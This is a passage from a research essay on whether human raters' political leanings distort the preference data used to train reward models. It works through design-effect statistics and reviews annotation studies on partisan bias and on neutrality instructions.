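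That is encouraging, because it suggests that opponents can read a political text in the same way. But reliability figures of this kind measure whether judges put the documents in a similar order, and two judges can agree on the order even if one of them places every document further towards his opponents' side. Stouffer also asked where a writer stood, not whether the writer had made a good case. A rater who can identify an answer as pro-immigration may still have trouble judging whether it is better than the other answer.

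It is unclear whether experience improves interviewers' judgement. NORC found signs that sorting answers into categories affected inexperienced interviewers' results more than those of experienced staff. But it also describes a survey in which ten very carefully trained interviewers judged which homes were dilapidated, and differences between them still accounted for 90% of the uncertainty in the final estimate.

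### How much can a few busy raters distort?

When each person makes many judgements, small differences between people become a large part of the total uncertainty, and survey statisticians have a formula for this effect. The 90% figure therefore doesn't mean that the ten interviewers disagreed about nearly every house.

They start with the intraclass correlation, written ρ (the Greek letter rho). It is the share of all the variation in the answers that lies between interviewers:

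ρ = variance between interviewers / total variance

If ρ is 0, knowing who did the interview tells you nothing about the answer. If ρ is 1, every respondent of a given interviewer gives the same answer. ρ is also the correlation between two answers that the same interviewer brought back, so those answers are partly repeats of each other. Suppose each answer has variance σ² and each interviewer does m interviews. The average of one interviewer's answers then has the variance

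(σ² / m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The first part is the variance you would get from m independent answers. The part in square brackets is the design effect, the factor by which the overlap inflates the variance. Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent answers that would be equally informative.

A ρ of 0.02 would be hard to notice in any one person's work. But if each interviewer does 50 interviews, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.98, so the survey is about half as informative as it looks. If 50 raters make 2,000 comparisons each with the same ρ, the design effect is 1 + 1,999 × 0.02, or about 41, and the 100,000 comparisons carry about as much information as 2,400 independent ones.

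Real values of ρ can be higher. In the Swiss panel, interviewers accounted for 2.2% to 5.5% of the variance, depending on the question. The table applies those shares, and the one from Uganda, to the same 50 raters. It is only a rough guide, since nobody knows whether raters resemble interviewers in this respect.

| ρ | Where the value comes from | Design effect | 100,000 comparisons are worth about |
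|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Illustration | 41 | 2,400 |
| 0.022 | Lipps and Lutz, opportunities for foreigners | 45 | 2,200 |
| 0.055 | Lipps and Lutz, EU membership and social spending | 111 | 900 |
| 0.30 | Di Maio and Fiala, political preferences | 601 | 170 |

Collecting more comparisons from the same 50 raters barely increases the effective sample size, which can never exceed the number of raters divided by ρ (50 / 0.02 = 2,500 in the illustration). Spreading the same 100,000 comparisons across 500 raters, at 200 each, lowers the design effect to about 5 and raises the effective sample size to about 20,000. InstructGPT's pool had close to 50 raters, though some of OpenAI's later pools were far larger.

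The calculation applies to one average at a time, such as how often raters choose the more left-leaning of two answers, so the figure of 2,400 comparisons doesn't apply to everything a reward model learns. Raters' politics may have no influence on pairs about recipes, and ρ would then be close to zero for those pairs. For political pairs, the design effect depends on how many of them each rater sees. If 2% of the 100,000 pairs are political, each of the 50 raters judges 40 of them, the design effect is only 1.78, and the 2,000 political comparisons are worth about 1,100.

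Hiring more raters averages out their individual quirks but not a lean they share, as the earlier example of stressed raters showed. The value of ρ indicates how fast the quirks shrink as raters are added. Suppose raters choose the left-leaning answer half the time on average, and ρ = 0.02. A typical rater is then about 7 percentage points above or below the average. Across 50 raters these differences mostly cancel out, leaving an error of about 1 point in the pool's average, and across 5,000 raters the error shrinks to 0.1. A 5-point lean shared by all the raters would stay at 5 points in both pools.

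ρ can't reveal a shared lean either, because it measures only how much raters differ from one another. If everyone leans the same way by the same amount, ρ is zero and agreement between raters looks excellent. NORC warned of this danger where interviewers all expect the same result. Their findings would match so well that "a false sense of security would prevail". A developer that only checks whether its raters agree has the same blind spot, and would need to compare them with people whose politics are different.

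## Do raters of different politics judge the same text differently?

Liberal and conservative raters often judge the same text differently, but how much they differ depends heavily on the text. Researchers can test this by recording raters' politics and giving both groups the same items. Many of these studies use social media posts, news articles or politicians' statements rather than chatbot answers. Several also ask raters for their own opinion, which is called descriptive annotation. In those studies, the gap between the two groups is what a neutrality instruction would have to remove, and it may be larger than the gap that would remain if raters were trying to be neutral.

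### Offensive posts, disputed claims and party names

In the best-known study, *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans how offensive and how racist they found 15 short posts, without defining either word. Five posts were prejudiced against Black people, such as one asking why there is no white history month. Five were harmless posts in African American English, and five were harmless posts with swearing, including a complaint about mosquito bites.

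Conservatives gave the five anti-Black posts clearly lower racism ratings than liberals did. The correlation between conservatism and these ratings was −0.44, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect negative one. Politics therefore accounted for about 19% (0.44 squared) of the variation in raters' average scores for these posts. Conservatives rated the other ten posts slightly more harshly than liberals did, but that relationship was much weaker.

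Sap and colleagues then imitated ordinary labelling work with 173 raters and 571 posts. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black raters judged each post. This time the two political groups didn't differ significantly on the anti-Black posts, but conservatives rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist than liberals did. The difference was largest for posts containing a slur that some Black speakers have reclaimed.

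| Kind of post | 641 raters, 15 posts (correlation with conservatism) | 173 raters, 571 posts (regression coefficient for conservatism) |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-Black, rated for racism | −0.44 | Not significant |
| African American English, rated for racism | 0.08 (borderline) | 0.21 |
| African American English, rated for offensiveness | Not significant | 0.14 |
| Swearing, rated for offensiveness | 0.17 | Not analysed separately |

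The columns use different statistics, so the sizes of their values aren't comparable, but the change in the first row is a reason not to rely on one set of 15 posts. The second study also had far fewer raters, so a real difference would be harder to detect.

Sap and colleagues also gave raters a questionnaire about resentment of minorities and denial of racial inequality. High scorers rated the anti-Black posts as less racist, with a correlation of −0.57 in the first study and a still significant relationship in the second. Politics wasn't the best predictor of ratings in either study. Political leaning is only a rough guide to these attitudes, so a pool with equal numbers of liberals and conservatives could still be unbalanced in its views on race.

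Judgements of truth can also differ by party, which matters because raters told to ignore their politics may rely on accuracy instead. *Data Bias Management* (Demartini, Roitero and Mizzaro, 2023) describes an experiment by La Barbera and colleagues in which people without fact-checking expertise judged how truthful politicians' statements were. Republican and Democratic voters each gave their own party's politicians higher scores than the other party's voters did. The gap appeared at every level of truthfulness assigned by expert fact-checkers, but Demartini and colleagues don't say how large it was. It could come from loyalty, trust in the speaker or what each side had already read about the subject, and a neutrality instruction directly addresses only loyalty.

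A party's name can change how people read a sentence. Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer found that people coding political texts were more likely to think a sentence supported immigration if they believed it came from a left-wing party, whatever the sentence said (cited in Plisiecki, Lenartowicz and colleagues, 2024, *High Risk of Political Bias in Black Box Emotion Inference Models*). Similarly, in NORC's experiment with the two recorded interviews, interviewers' expectations of a speaker mattered more than their own opinions.

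Plisiecki and colleagues suspected that raters' feelings about politicians had affected their Polish model, which predicts how positive or negative a text is. They had trained it on 10,000 social media texts labelled by 20 psychology students. The students were told to rate the emotion they read in the text, which is different from reporting their own reaction. Given only a politician's name, the model still scored politicians from the right-wing ruling coalition about 3 to 6 points lower, out of 100, than those from the four opposition groups. When the team removed 459 texts that mentioned the politicians and retrained the model, the gaps shrank to about 1 to 4 points.

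Plisiecki and colleagues concluded that the students had unwittingly rated texts about politicians according to their own politics. That is plausible, but the study did not directly compare labels from left-wing and right-wing raters. Fifteen students later answered two political questions anonymously. All 15 supported gay people's freedom to live as they wished, but they were split on income differences. If a progressive lean had caused the gaps, politicians from the far-right opposition should have scored worst. The model scored them about as high as politicians of the centre, which fits dislike of the government better than a left-right lean.

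The team also found that the average label on texts mentioning a politician did little to predict the model's score for that politician's name. This is hard to reconcile with any explanation based on the students' politics, because if students had been marking down texts about the ruling coalition, those averages should have accounted for much of the effect. Differences in tone between the texts could have hidden this pattern, but the study is still weaker evidence about raters than its conclusion suggests.

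### Small or missing differences

An older Dutch study of news articles found no obvious political divide. For *DpgMedia2019*, Yeh, Loni and colleagues (2019) asked 3,926 newspaper subscribers how biased they found articles they had read, and in which direction. About 48% of the self-descriptions were on the left and 19% on the right. Yeh and colleagues suspected that readers' politics would affect the ratings, but found no significant difference in how often each political group chose each option. The extreme right stood out, but it made up only 0.14% of the self-descriptions.

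This null result deserves some weight, because the readers judged slant directly and had only brief instructions. However, Yeh and colleagues report no formal test, and readers chose which articles to rate from newspapers they already subscribed to. The comparison also pooled all the articles. If left-wing and right-wing readers each called the other side's articles biased, both groups might use the word "biased" equally often while disagreeing about every article. The question about the direction of bias should have revealed some of this disagreement, but it showed no clear pattern either, except on the extreme right. Still, readers agreed so little about the articles (0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) that a modest political difference would have been hard to see.

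In a more recent study, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each rated the same 150 chatbot prompts from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (maximum potential harm), using their own values and judgement. Differences between liberals and conservatives therefore can't come from seeing different prompts. Liberals gave somewhat lower harm ratings. Politics was one of the stronger predictors among the traits recorded, but all the traits in the model together accounted for only 2.3% of the variance in ratings. Including combinations of traits raised this to 6.9%. Features of the prompts, such as whether they involved crime or harm to children, accounted for 27.3%.

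Neither conservatives nor liberals are stricter in general. In the first study by Sap and colleagues, conservatives were more lenient about anti-Black posts and harsher about swearing. In *PluriHarms*, they saw more harm in the requests than liberals did. A developer therefore can't correct for raters' politics by shifting all conservatives' or all liberals' scores by a fixed amount.

*PluriHarms* tested judgements of users' requests, whereas a rater compares answers. The study of balanced approval by Stray and colleagues is closer to a rater's task because its participants rated chatbot answers, but, as in *PluriHarms*, they gave personal judgements.

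### Does politics explain too little to matter?

Several studies find that raters' backgrounds explain little of the variation in how they label text. If so, a developer might reasonably worry more about unclear prompts or careless work than about raters' politics.

Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, measured this for ten sets of labels. They split the variation in each set into a part associated with the text, a part associated with raters' recorded traits, and a remainder. The traits always included basic demographics such as age and gender, and sometimes attitudes and habits. For comparison, they ran a similar analysis of how Americans voted in the 2012 presidential election.

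| Judgement | Raters' traits | The text | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential vote, 2012 | 72% | No text involved | 28% |
| Toxicity, large dataset from Kumar and colleagues | 11% | 24% | 65% |
| Irony | 9% | 20% | 71% |
| Toxicity, data from Sap and colleagues | 4.5% | 57% | 39% |
| Politeness of emails | 1.4% | 44% | 55% |

Traits accounted for between 1.4% and 10.6% of the variance in nine of the ten sets, and 0.5% in the other. Someone's background predicts their vote far better than it predicts their opinion of a rude comment. Hu and Collier didn't separate politics from the other traits, so politics alone presumably accounts for even less of the variance.

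In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tried to predict how individual raters would label text. They used 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 people, drawn from the large dataset in the table. Their baseline model learned each rater's habits from that person's own labels. They then added a component shared by everyone of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they assigned raters to groups at random.

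Knowing the real groups didn't significantly improve the predictions. For example, the baseline scored 62.2 out of 100 for women, the model with real gender groups 62.3 and the one with random groups 62.4. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) reached a similar result by fine-tuning large language models. Adding raters' gender, age, race and education didn't significantly help, but training on a person's own labels helped by a relatively large margin.

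These results are good evidence against assuming that what is true of a group of raters on average is true of each member, which is the "ecological fallacy" in the title. But neither study tested politics, and a null result doesn't show that groups agree. If conservatives are more lenient about some kind of post, a model trained on one conservative's past labels already reflects some of that leniency, so adding the rater's party as an input helps little. Orlikowski and colleagues acknowledge that group differences might matter more if the texts were about those groups, as they were in the study by Sap and colleagues.

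Hu and Collier's calculation assumes that a trait raises or lowers a rater's scores by the same amount on every text, a limitation that matters even more for political slant. Suppose liberals give left-leaning answers 80 out of 100 and right-leaning answers 60, and conservatives do the reverse. With equal numbers of each kind of answer, both groups average 70. The calculation would then attribute none of the variance to politics and leave the disagreement unexplained, even though the groups differ by 20 points on every answer. Sap and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in practice, where conservatives were more lenient on some posts and harsher on others. To detect a political lean in preference data, researchers have to record which way each answer leans and then check whether raters favour their own side.

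The share also depends on which texts the researchers include. *PluriHarms* covers prompts from harmless questions to clearly dangerous requests, and almost anyone will rate the two ends far apart. That adds a lot of variance unrelated to the rater, which Li and colleagues point out limits the share that raters' traits could explain. Removing the easy prompts would make the political share larger, even if raters judged the remaining prompts exactly as before.

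### How a small share can still move an average

Politics can shift the overall result when most raters lean the same way, even if it explains only 2% of the variance in their choices. Simple algebra shows how much the share of variance explained and the size of the shift can differ.

Suppose a fraction p of the raters are liberal and the rest are conservative. Each chooses between a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer of equal quality. Let d be the difference between how often liberals and conservatives choose the left-leaning answer, and m how often the whole pool chooses it. The share of variance that politics explains is then

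p(1 − p)d² / m(1 − m)

In a balanced pool where half of all choices go to each answer, p and m are both 0.5, so the formula reduces to d². A share of 2% therefore means that d is about 0.14, or 14 percentage points. Liberals choose the left-leaning answer about 57% of the time and conservatives about 43%, a larger difference than "2% of the variance" suggests.

The next table keeps the same gap but changes the mix of raters.

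| Liberal share of the pool | Left-leaning answer chosen | Variance explained by politics |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.0% | 2.0% |
| 80% | 54.2% | 1.3% |
| 95% | 56.4% | 0.4% |
| 100% | 57.1% | 0% |

As the pool becomes more lopsided, the result moves further from 50%, but politics explains a smaller share of the variance. In the last row it explains none, because all the raters have the same politics. A developer who measured only this share would be most reassured when the labels were most slanted. Like the interviewers discussed earlier, raters may agree because they all lean the same way.

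The shift would carry over into a reward model's scores. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, if a pool of raters chooses the left-leaning answer 54.2% of the time, that answer scores about 0.17 higher than the other, even though the two answers are equally good.

But the effect is largest on close calls and much weaker when one answer is plainly better. Suppose balanced raters would choose the better answer about 95% of the time. With a political lean of the same strength, raters whose side the answer favours would choose it about 96% of the time, and raters on the other side about 93%. So if a developer's political pairs usually contain one careless answer and one good one, even a politically lopsided pool of raters may do little damage.

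The pools in these studies were often politically unbalanced. Sap and colleagues screened people to get a politically diverse group, but their first study still had 59% liberals and 29% conservatives. The *COBRA Frames* pool also leaned liberal. Sap and colleagues also say that the makers of some hate speech datasets chose crowdworkers for their liberal views. None of this shows which way today's commercial raters lean.

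### Are the choices stable enough to carry a political lean?

Another, more basic objection is that a rater's choice may not express any view, political or otherwise, if the rater would choose differently next week. Ghafouri and colleagues make this argument using data from *PluriHarms* and from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot answers.

Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM in which the same person gave clearly different scores to an identical prompt and answer. One rater scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They judged that 57% of the cases were "non-attitudes", where the rater had no real preference, and another 32% were "constructed preferences", which people form on the spot from whatever catches their attention. For example, someone scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54,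 possibly because it seemed fair-minded the first time and evasive the second.

These percentages describe only cases the researchers had already picked out as inconsistent, so they don't show how common non-attitudes are. All 18 cases involving generic exchanges, such as greetings, were classed as non-attitudes, but none of the four involving contested values was. Four cases are too few to establish much, though they fit the idea that people are more likely to have a real view when a question touches their values.

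Wording can also change a judgement. *PluriHarms* contains three pairs of prompts that ask for essentially the same thing in different words. In 70.8% of the comparisons, a rater's two scores were within 15 points of each other, but in 16.7% they were more than 30 points apart. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

Ghafouri and colleagues' estimate that removing inconsistent raters flipped 18.6% of harm verdicts seems too high. Their appendix describes simulated panels of five raters, drawn from all raters, the more consistent half or the less consistent half. Panels from the more consistent half reached a different verdict from panels of all raters on 17 of the 150 prompts, so removing the inconsistent raters flipped 11.3% of verdicts. Panels from the less consistent half differed on 11 prompts. The 18.6% figure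 appears to add the two results, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%. Even 11.3% is probably too high for ordinary prompts, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline ones, where a small shift can change the majority.

The measure of inconsistency is also debatable. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or harm to children, and counted raters as inconsistent if their scores varied a lot within a theme. But prompts on the same theme can range from mild to severe, so a careful rater who distinguishes between them could look less consistent than one who gives every prompt about harm to children a 95. This may help explain why the "consistent" half gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average.

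In *PluriHarms*, raters' political views did not predict how inconsistent their ratings were. In a model of 97 raters, the coefficient for political views was −0.015 (standard error 0.012), which is indistinguishable from zero. The lower harm ratings from liberals in that dataset are therefore unlikely to come from liberals rating less consistently.

If raters on both sides are about equally inconsistent, their inconsistency should mostly make the difference between the sides look smaller. For example, if politics explains 4% of the variance in the stable part of raters' judgements, but half of all the variance in their scores is momentary, politics will appear to explain only 2%. Averaging several judgements by the same person cancels some of this noise. This may be one reason politics looked so important in the first study by Sap and colleagues, where each rater's score for anti-Black posts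 averaged five judgements.

Raters without settled opinions can still have a political lean. A rater with no view on zoning may choose an answer because it sounds like something their own side would say. Rewording the answer might remove that preference, but thousands of raters who see the same wording could respond to it in the same way. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish random answers, which average out, from variation that follows features such as wording, which does not.

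Working conditions could also make ratings vary. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that stress from labelling disturbing material could carry over when a rater moves to preference work. If so, researchers who compare liberal and conservative raters should check that both groups do the same kind of work. Otherwise they could mistake the effects of working conditions for those of politics.

Repeating questions won't show whether raters interpret a term differently. Ghafouri and colleagues note that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, and that both can be perfectly consistent. Raters who disagree about what counts as neutral can also each be consistent.

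## Do instructions reduce the difference?

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether neutrality instructions keep raters' politics out of preference data. Researchers could test this by recording raters' politics, giving a neutrality instruction to a randomly chosen half of them, and training separate reward models on the liberals' and conservatives' choices in each half. If the instruction worked, the liberals' and conservatives' models would be more alike in the half that received it.

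Two large datasets contain only ratings made without a neutrality instruction. Stray and colleagues collected 208,152 evaluations of AI answers based on participants' personal approval. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports rankings of chatbot answers by 3,603 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who were told to rely solely on their own opinions and preferences.

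The missing experiment needn't be large. Suppose that, without the instruction, liberals choose the left-leaning answer 57% of the time and conservatives choose it 43% of the time, and that the instruction halves this 14-point gap. With n choices from each of the four groups (liberals and conservatives, with and without the instruction), the estimated change in the gap has a standard error of about 1/√n. An 80% chance of detecting a 7-point change requires a standard error of 2.5 points, so n is 1,600 and the total is 6,400 independent choices. Choices by the same rater are correlated, so more would be needed. If each rater judged 40 pairs and the intraclass correlation were 0.02, the design effect of 1.78 from the earlier survey example would raise the total to about 11,400 choices, or 285 raters. Detecting a difference between the reward models would probably take more data.

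For now, the evidence comes from experiments on other tasks, such as labelling hate speech or rating news articles.

### Detailed rules make raters agree

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) recruited 60 people in Britain through Mechanical Turk and randomly assigned them to three groups of 20. Everyone labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The team chose posts that earlier raters had disagreed on, to encourage disagreement.

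| Group | Question | Other instructions | Agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal opinion | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | Disregard what other people might think | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Short definition | Does the post meet the criteria for hate speech? | A one-sentence definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Detailed rules | Does the post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Full guidelines, and disregard your own feelings | 93.7% | 0.78 |

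The last column corrects for agreement that would happen by chance. If raters call most posts harmless, two of them will often agree even if neither has read the post. κ (the Greek letter kappa) measures how far raters get beyond that:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ is 1 if raters always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than they would by chance. The published figures imply that chance agreement in the personal-opinion group was about 67%, so κ is (0.739 − 0.674) / (1 − 0.674), or 0.20. Raters in that group agreed 74% of the time, which is only about 7 points better than chance. In the detailed-rules group, chance agreement was about 71% and the raters reached 94%.

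That is a large improvement, but Röttger and colleagues changed two things at once. Only the detailed-rules group received full guidelines, and only that group was told to disregard its own feelings. A fourth group given that instruction but no guidelines would have shown the instruction's separate effect. The guidelines are the more likely cause, because raters who set their feelings aside still need some idea of what counts as hate speech. The short definition evidently didn't provide a usable one, since the raters who received it agreed with each other no more than those giving their own opinion.

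Röttger and colleagues don't expect rules to eliminate subjectivity. Guidelines always have gaps, which raters fill with their own judgement, and implicit biases may persist even where the guidance is explicit. They cite a 2019 study by Sap and others in which targeted prompts reduced racial bias in hate speech labels but did not eliminate it.

The experiment also didn't record the raters' politics, so it can't show whether the rules brought liberals and conservatives closer together. But high agreement limits how often a mixed group can split along party lines. Suppose the detailed-rules group had consisted of ten liberals and ten conservatives. If they split along party lines on a post, 100 of the 190 pairs of raters would disagree, or 53%. Over all 200 posts, pairs disagreed 6.3% of the time, so at most about 24 posts could have had a perfect party split. In the personal-opinion group,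 the maximum would have been 99.

No such limit applies to raters who share a lean, but agreement can be a poor guide to political bias even in a politically mixed group. *Investigating Vaccine Buyer's Remorse* (2026) had Democrats, Republicans and independents label social media comments about COVID-19 vaccination. They agreed most about the subject of a comment (κ = 0.51), but this was the only one of three labels on which the parties differed significantly. They agreed less about vaccination status (0.43) and regret (0.45), where the study found no systematic party difference.

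### What happens when the definition changes?

In *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026) asked 354 Americans to rate news articles for bias. Each person read six articles from a set of 300 and rated them from 1 to 6 for political, gender, linguistic and "context" bias, which includes leaving out relevant facts. For each kind of bias, the researchers randomly gave participants one of three definitions, in a short or long version. The three definitions of political bias were about uneven praise and blame, which side's scandals an article covers, and framing, such as saying a government "caved" or that it "responded to public concerns".

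The choice of definition affected ratings of linguistic bias more than ratings of political bias. Articles averaged 3.77 for linguistic bias when the definition was about loaded words and 2.97 when it was about demeaning labels. For political bias, the largest difference between definitions was 0.19 points. The long versions of the definitions made a significant difference only for linguistic bias, and that effect was smaller than the effect of which definition was used.

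This result is consistent with the success of detailed rules in the hate speech experiment if extra text helps when it settles decisions for the rater and does little when it repeats a decision already made. Wessel and colleagues wrote their long definitions to explain the same idea with more examples, and deliberately left out borderline cases that might change how people understood it. Full guidelines presumably settle some of those cases. A longer reminder to be neutral would also be repetition, so by this explanation it would do little.

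Participants' own politics seemed to matter very little. Wessel and colleagues report that the effect of political orientation was within 0.10 points on the six-point scale for all four kinds of bias. They used an equivalence test, which gives stronger evidence of a negligible effect than finding no significant effect in an ordinary test, because an ordinary test can miss a real effect when the sample is too small. They first chose the smallest effect they would care about, 0.10 points in either direction. They then ran one test to rule out an effect of +0.10 or more and another to rule out an effect of −0.10 or less. They could conclude that the effect was negligible only if both tests succeeded.

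For example, an estimate of 0.03 with a standard error of 0.02 would pass, because the 90% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 0.06. The same estimate with a standard error of 0.06 would fail, because the interval runs from about −0.07 to 0.13, so a study can't pass merely because it is small or noisy.

But Wessel and colleagues don't specify whether the limit of 0.10 points applies to one step on the scale participants used to describe their politics, which ran from 0 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative). If it does, the test allows a difference of up to 0.7 points between the two ends, more than three times the largest difference between definitions of political bias. The limit is unlikely to apply to the difference between the two ends. With about 2,100 ratings for each kind of bias, a rough calculation suggests that the standard error of that difference would be around 0.1, too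 large to pass the test.

The experiment also had no group without a definition, so it is unclear whether the definitions removed a political difference or there would have been none anyway, as in the Dutch newspaper study by Yeh and colleagues. The experiment did not test a neutrality instruction either. Its rating question began "In my opinion", which if anything invited people to use their own standards.

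### How an average of zero can hide a political lean

Averages can hide opposite leans, as the earlier example of answers scored out of 100 showed, so raters could still favour their own side even if the estimate were zero with no margin of error. In these invented ratings, a higher number means that the rater saw more bias.

| Raters | Left-leaning articles | Right-leaning articles | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
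| Liberals | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Conservatives | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |

Both groups judge a text more favourably when it agrees with them (a congruence effect), but the average effect of political orientation is exactly zero and would pass any equivalence test.

To detect the pattern, researchers need to test whether the effect of a rater's politics depends on which way the article leans, which is called an interaction. In the table, liberals rate right-leaning articles 1 point higher than left-leaning ones, and conservatives rate them 1 point lower. The interaction is the difference between +1 and −1, or 2 points.

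An uneven selection of articles would have revealed part of the problem. If two thirds had leaned left, liberals would have averaged 3.33 and conservatives 3.67. Wessel and colleagues drew their articles from left-wing, centrist and right-wing outlets, which is good practice but makes a congruence effect more likely to cancel out in the averages.

They report no test of whether participants' politics interacted with the outlet's leaning. They recorded both and released the ratings, so anyone could run this test without new data. Until someone does, the result is decent evidence that neither side sees more bias everywhere, but it doesn't show that either side judges its own articles by the same standard as its opponents'.

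### Do different guidelines change the party gap?

*The Sensitivity of Annotator Bias to Task Definitions in Argument Mining* (Jakobsen, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment that both varied the instructions and compared political groups. People from four demographic backgrounds looked for arguments in the same documents under four different guidelines. Liberals and conservatives differed in what they recognised as an argument, and the size of the difference depended on the guidelines. This is the most direct evidence that the wording of a task can increase or reduce the effect of raters' political leanings. But the experiment changed the definition of the task, so it doesn't show what happens when researchers keep the definition and add a reminder to be neutral.

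In a later study, *Reducing annotator bias by belief elicitation*, Jakobsen, Bjerre-Nielsen and Böhm (2024) found that Democrats and Republicans can judge statements differently even when given a definition that has nothing to do with politics. They gave both groups a simple definition of an argument, with examples, and asked how far they agreed that various statements met it. The researchers chose only statements they thought met the definition, such as that more guns mean less crime or that a higher minimum wage would help people out of poverty. In a pilot study, judgements of six of the 14 statements showed a political bias. Some raters evidently had trouble judging whether a statement was an argument separately from whether they found it persuasive.

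After people had judged the statements, the researchers asked them to estimate how other participants had judged the same statements on average. In the larger experiment, with 1,260 people, the researchers described the others as half Democrats and half Republicans. In a smaller one, with 330 people, they asked for a separate estimate for each party and averaged the two. In both experiments, Democrats and Republicans differed less in their estimates than in their own judgements. Offering a bonus for accurate estimates made no noteworthy difference.

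Changing the question seems to have reduced rater lean without anyone asking for neutrality. However, the experiments used only statements that had already shown a party gap, and everyone gave their own judgement first, so no randomly assigned group made only estimates. The answer format may also have exaggerated the improvement. Participants gave their own judgement as a single point between 0 and 1 but their estimate as a range, and the researchers used the range's midpoint. The midpoint of a wide range cannot be near 0 or 1, so wide ranges would bring the two parties' answers closer together whatever participants believed.

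Even if every rater correctly predicted the average judgement of a mixed population, the labels would match that average, including any error both parties share. They would also record what raters think other people believe, which may not be what a developer wants when it asks which answer is more accurate.

### When raters know which party is speaking

The party-name effect mentioned earlier comes from a small experiment. In *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts*, Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2017) gave ten people 200 statements on immigration from Austrian election manifestos. They randomly attached party names to the statements and left some unlabelled. People were more likely to code a statement as pro-immigration if it carried the Greens' name. The names of the mainstream centre-left and centre-right parties had no effect.

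The paper's abstract reports that the populist radical right party's name made people less likely to choose the anti-immigration category. But *Whose truth is it anyway?* (van der Velden, Loecherbach and colleagues, 2025) says the finding was that the name made them more likely to choose it, as one would expect if people were relying on the party's reputation.

The results suggest that people used the names mainly to interpret ambiguous statements. Telling a rater not to favour the Greens would not address this, because a rater who uses the Greens' reputation to make sense of a vague sentence is trying to interpret it correctly.

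Van der Velden and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 2,000 people in the Netherlands and repeated it with 2,000 in the United States. Participants read a party's statement and had to identify the party's position. The researchers randomly varied whether people saw the party's name or an "X", and whether the statement was clear or vague. In one clear American statement, Republicans wanted to make immigration more difficult. In the vague version, they said that many immigrants were crossing the border, which strictly speaking is not a policy position.

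People almost always read the clear sentences correctly. The distance between their own ideology and the party's made practically no difference overall. On vague sentences it sometimes made a difference of about 5 to 10 percentage points, but the direction depended on the country and on whether the researchers counted an implied position as a correct answer. This is weaker evidence of ideological bias than the paper's abstract suggests. The result is also encouraging for developers, because it means people with very different politics can agree on what a clear text says.

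Hiding the party's name did not reduce the effect of ideological distance in either country, though that effect was already small. In an exploratory analysis, hiding the name made people about 15 percentage points more likely to be right about the vague sentences, and the share who read a position into a sentence that contained none fell from 85% to 80%. On immigration, however, hiding the name made people more likely to read in a position. The name seems to matter most when the text is vague, which is also when a rater comparing two answers has to rely most on their own judgement.

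### Does it help to tell people to be fair?

The best-known comparison of a plain appeal for fairness with a more specific instruction is *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984). The paper reports two experiments, one on how people assess evidence about social issues and another on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. In the first, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read about research on whether it deters murder. The researchers told some participants to be as objective and unbiased as possible, and others to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had reached the opposite result.

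Asking people to be unbiased did little to stop them from finding research more convincing when it supported what they already believed. Asking them to consider the opposite reduced this bias much more, probably because it gave them a specific task. Someone who already feels fair has no reason to change anything when told to be fair, but may notice a double standard when they have to imagine the same study with a different result.

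A rater could apply the same check to a preference pair. Suppose a conservative rater prefers an answer against a wealth tax because the answer in favour cites only one economist. The rater could ask whether one economist would have seemed enough in an answer against the tax. But participants in the 1984 experiment assessed only a small amount of evidence, and it is unclear whether paid raters would keep up this effort over hundreds of pairs.

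Judges sometimes give jurors an even harder instruction, which is to disregard inadmissible evidence they have already heard. In a 2006 meta-analysis of 48 studies, Nancy Steblay and colleagues found that such evidence still influenced verdicts after the instruction. Jurors complied better when the judge explained why the evidence was inadmissible.

Jurors' willingness to ignore evidence also depends on why the judge excludes it. In a 1997 experiment by Saul Kassin and Samuel Sommers, mock jurors largely ignored an incriminating recording when the judge excluded it as unreliable. They were less willing to ignore it when the judge's reason was that the police had obtained it illegally, presumably because they still thought it was true. Raters' political beliefs are more like the illegal recording. A rater who is convinced that abortion is murder and is told to set that belief aside has to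 ignore something they consider both true and important.

An appeal to honesty might remove one kind of lean, the bias that people know they are expressing. Reichman University's *Less Partisan but No More Competent* examines whether people who classify statements as fact or opinion along party lines believe their answers or want to send a partisan message. In its four survey experiments in the United States and Israel, with 10,614 respondents in total, people became less partisan but no better at the task. A rater who is deliberately making a political point could probably stop. But paid raters may have less reason to make one than anonymous survey respondents, since an employer can check their work. In that case, an appeal to honesty would have less bias to remove.

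### Which kinds of instruction have evidence behind them?

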